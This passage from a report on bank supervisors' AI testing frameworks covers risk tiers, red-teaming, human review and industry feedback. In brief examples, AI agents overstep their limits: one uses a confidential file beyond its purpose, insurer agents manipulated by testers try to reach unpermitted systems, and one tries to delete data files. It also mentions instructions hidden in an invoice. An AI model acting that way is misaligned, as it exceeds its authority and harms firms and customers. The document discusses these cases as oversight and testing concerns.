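| 2, high | Acts while a person monitors it, or strongly influences a decision | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling money-laundering alerts, changes to internal code |
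| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action; no access to customer or financial data; a person controls it fully | General coding help, answering employees' questions |

The portfolio agent would be in Tier 1 because it has access to the market. The same language model would be in Tier 4 if it only answered employees' questions about holiday leave.

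Other cases are harder to assign to a tier. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance (where the system came from). Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that there is no mandatory formula for combining them and no fixed set of controls for each tier. An agent that closes money-laundering alerts while an investigator watches is a Tier 2 example. But if it closes 5,000 alerts a day and the investigator looks at 50, an examiner might reasonably put it in Tier 1.

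Steptoe adds that an agent's risk can change when its authority changes, even if the model stays the same. A bank that lets a research agent place orders has moved it from Tier 3 to Tier 1, so the bank should then decide again which tests the agent needs.

### Testing and validation in the OCC framework

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again after a material change. At both points, it may also document the agent's purpose, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must step in. In this report's terms, that document is a specification, and Greenberg Traurig advises banks to make it testable.

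Crowell & Moring report that examiners may treat an agent's activity outside its approved purpose as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. The research agent that found the right revenue figure in a confidential merger file would fail this standard. To apply it, a bank needs logs it can compare with the agent's permissions.

The framework mentions tests including hostile tests, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and the use of a language model as a judge. How rigorous, frequent and independent the tests should be may depend on the stakes. The OCC specifies no benchmark, number of trials or maximum failure rate, so a bank cannot tell from the framework whether an attack success rate of 6.7% would satisfy an examiner. It would be unwise to assume that it would for a payments agent.

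The OCC accepts much of the previous section's argument about validation. Steptoe reports that checking a system only once may be insufficient if its outputs vary or if updates, prompts or a third party can change its behaviour. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank's monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could do serious harm.

The framework also covers human review, and distinguishes approval before an action from monitoring by somebody who can intervene. Crowell & Moring quote its warning against reducing people's role to "a nominal click". The reviewer needs the expertise, information, time and authority to refuse. An employee who had to approve 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day would have 14.4 seconds for each, without a break. A bank that relies on this review should test whether the employee catches errors planted by testers.

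Greenberg Traurig also lists controls that stop an agent or limit the damage, such as rate limits, kill switches and fallback processes that the bank has tested. The bank remains accountable when a vendor supplies the agent, even if the vendor built it on another company's model.

### How much force the OCC framework has

The framework creates no enforceable standard. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The law firms still advise banks to read it closely because it indicates what examiners may ask. That advice seems right, although the firms have a commercial interest in giving it.

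An examiner's strongest ordinary tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. Under OCC and FDIC standards that took effect on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework, examiners can issue one only for an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that creates a material financial risk. Crowell & Moring conclude that departing from the framework is not enough in itself.

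Suppose a bank releases a payments agent without running any hostile tests. An examiner can point out the gap, but cannot issue a formal finding merely because the framework mentions such tests. If the agent has already mishandled customers' disputes in breach of the US rules on electronic transfers, the examiner can cite that violation. If the agent controls enough money to put the bank at material financial risk, the examiner may be able to act before any loss occurs. The new standards make it difficult to stop an agent in advance if it could do a small amount of harm to many customers but does not endanger the bank and has not yet broken a law.

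State regulators also examine banks. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework, which Steptoe describes as similarly risk-based.

### International practices and other countries' guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a final set of 12 practices for AI on 15 October 2026. Four cover firm-wide governance and eight the life cycle of an individual AI system, from risk assessment to dealings with suppliers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the practices are voluntary and that firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

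Under the FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), firms would preferably set thresholds before they see any test results, deciding which results are acceptable, which need investigation and which indicate a serious problem. During development, they would test for accuracy, stability across repeats of the same task, and performance under extreme inputs. After release, they would repeat these tests, add new data and look for drift. The FSB acknowledges that thresholds are harder to set for agents and that some tasks have no verified right answer to test against.

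One of its case studies describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing model. In tests, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. Accounts like this are valuable because firms rarely publicise releases they call off.

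DIGIT reports another case from the final version, involving a life insurer. During testing, people could manipulate the insurer's AI agents into trying to reach systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The two case studies show that such tests can find serious faults, but neither gives failure rates.

For agents, the draft recommends red-teaming before and after release, including tests of how agents interact. It suggests that firms restrict an agent's contact with outside systems until they are confident it is safe, require a person's approval for transactions above a set value, and perhaps deny agents direct access to payment systems. It also suggests checking the people who oversee agents. If a reviewer approves every recommendation unchanged, the firm should find out whether the recommendations are consistently good or the reviewer is no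 longer reading them.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it can cover a language model that SR 26-2 would exclude. Banks should rank their models by importance and complexity, test them in development, have independent staff validate them and give a named senior manager overall responsibility. The regulator can use the statement, which is not itself a rule, to judge whether a bank has met the rules on risk management.

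In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that expressly include agents. A financial firm would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and match the testing before deployment to that rating. The authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but it considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk. That gives a firm a more direct reason to comply than the OCC framework does.

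In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is not a financial supervisor, outlined a draft standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in any industry. A common standard could help a bank compare two vendors that both claim to have tested their agents thoroughly. The standard would be voluntary, and the bank or its supervisor would still have to decide how many wrong payments to tolerate.

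| Rule or guidance | Evidence it asks for | When | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Tests of behaviour, exchange connections and stressed conditions; pre-trade limits | Before use, after substantial updates, and yearly | Binding |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Working pre-trade controls | Before each order, with a yearly review | Binding |
| EU AI Act (credit scoring) | Tests against preset thresholds; conformity assessment | Before release and after substantial modification | Binding from December 2027 |
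| US SR 26-2 | Soundness, outcomes and monitoring, but not for agents | Throughout a model's life | Guidance, not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Defined purpose, hostile tests, effective human review, monitoring | Before release, after material changes and in use | Resource for examiners, not enforceable |
| FSB practices | Preset thresholds, development tests, red-teaming, monitoring | Before and after release | Voluntary |
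| UK SS1/23 | Development tests and independent validation | Before use and periodically | Supervisory expectation |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Tests in proportion to risk, monitoring, control of changes | Before release and in use | Not binding, but affects the supervisor's assessment |
| NIST draft | A general method for testing and validation | Depends on the tester's purpose | Voluntary |

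None of these requires formal proof, a profitable live trial or a simulated market, so a broker that proves its pre-trade check correct goes beyond what the law requires. Testing how agents interact is the least developed area. The EU regulation prohibits trading algorithms from contributing to disorderly markets, but each firm tests its own algorithms and cannot see its competitors'.

### Industry's objections and the supervisors' answers

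The FSB invited comments on its draft until 22 July 2026. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks. Its main concern was that authorities might turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). It wanted the final version to remain principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral.

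There is a good argument for this, because a case study from a life insurer may be a poor guide for a broker, and a fixed list of attacks goes out of date as soon as attackers learn a new one. Firms might also meet a requirement for 1,000 hostile tests by writing easy ones.

The American Bankers Association also liked the draft's proportionate approach, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA offers improvements for FSB’s ‘sound practices’ in AI adoption* (2026). It suggested a better definition of machine learning, more examples from community banks, and a reorganised and consolidated list that banks of all sizes could apply. It encouraged US agencies to draw on the practices in their own policy, which suggests that banks object more to rigid rules than to supervisors' interest in testing.

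Respondents outside the industry had different concerns. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, from a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". The qualification matters because a firm can follow all 12 practices and still release an agent that sells the same shares at the same moment as every other firm's agent. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* argued that independent assessors can see gaps that organisations' own attestations don't show. EthicAI has an interest in this argument because it sells such assessments, but TSB's reliance on its supplier's letter of confidence is a good example of the problem.

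The FSB's final practices remain voluntary and do not form an international standard, which was the industry's main request. The FSB kept 12 practices despite the call to consolidate them, and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third parties.

The FSB's position on agents became stricter. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB attributed the changes to the feedback it received, growing interest in agents and the distinct risks of agents.

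The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version instead warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a manager who has watched a new employee handle 50 payments sensibly can expect some common sense with the next one, but an agent with the same record may still follow an instruction that someone hid in an invoice. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

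Although the practices are voluntary, the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing duties, such as the duty to keep systems resilient. Firms could then face much of the burden of a binding rule without knowing clearly how much testing is enough. Firms that ask for principles instead of prescribed tests have to accept some of this uncertainty, because supervisors then have to judge the firms' tests afterwards.

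The EU's trading regulation requires every trading system to have certain controls, such as a kill function and limits on orders, but lets each firm design the tests of its algorithm's behaviour. Supervisors could similarly require every agent that makes payments to have a spending cap outside its control and a tested way to stop it, while letting each firm choose the amounts. Requiring approval for payments above $500 might suit a retail customer's shopping agent, but it would be impractical for a securities dealer.
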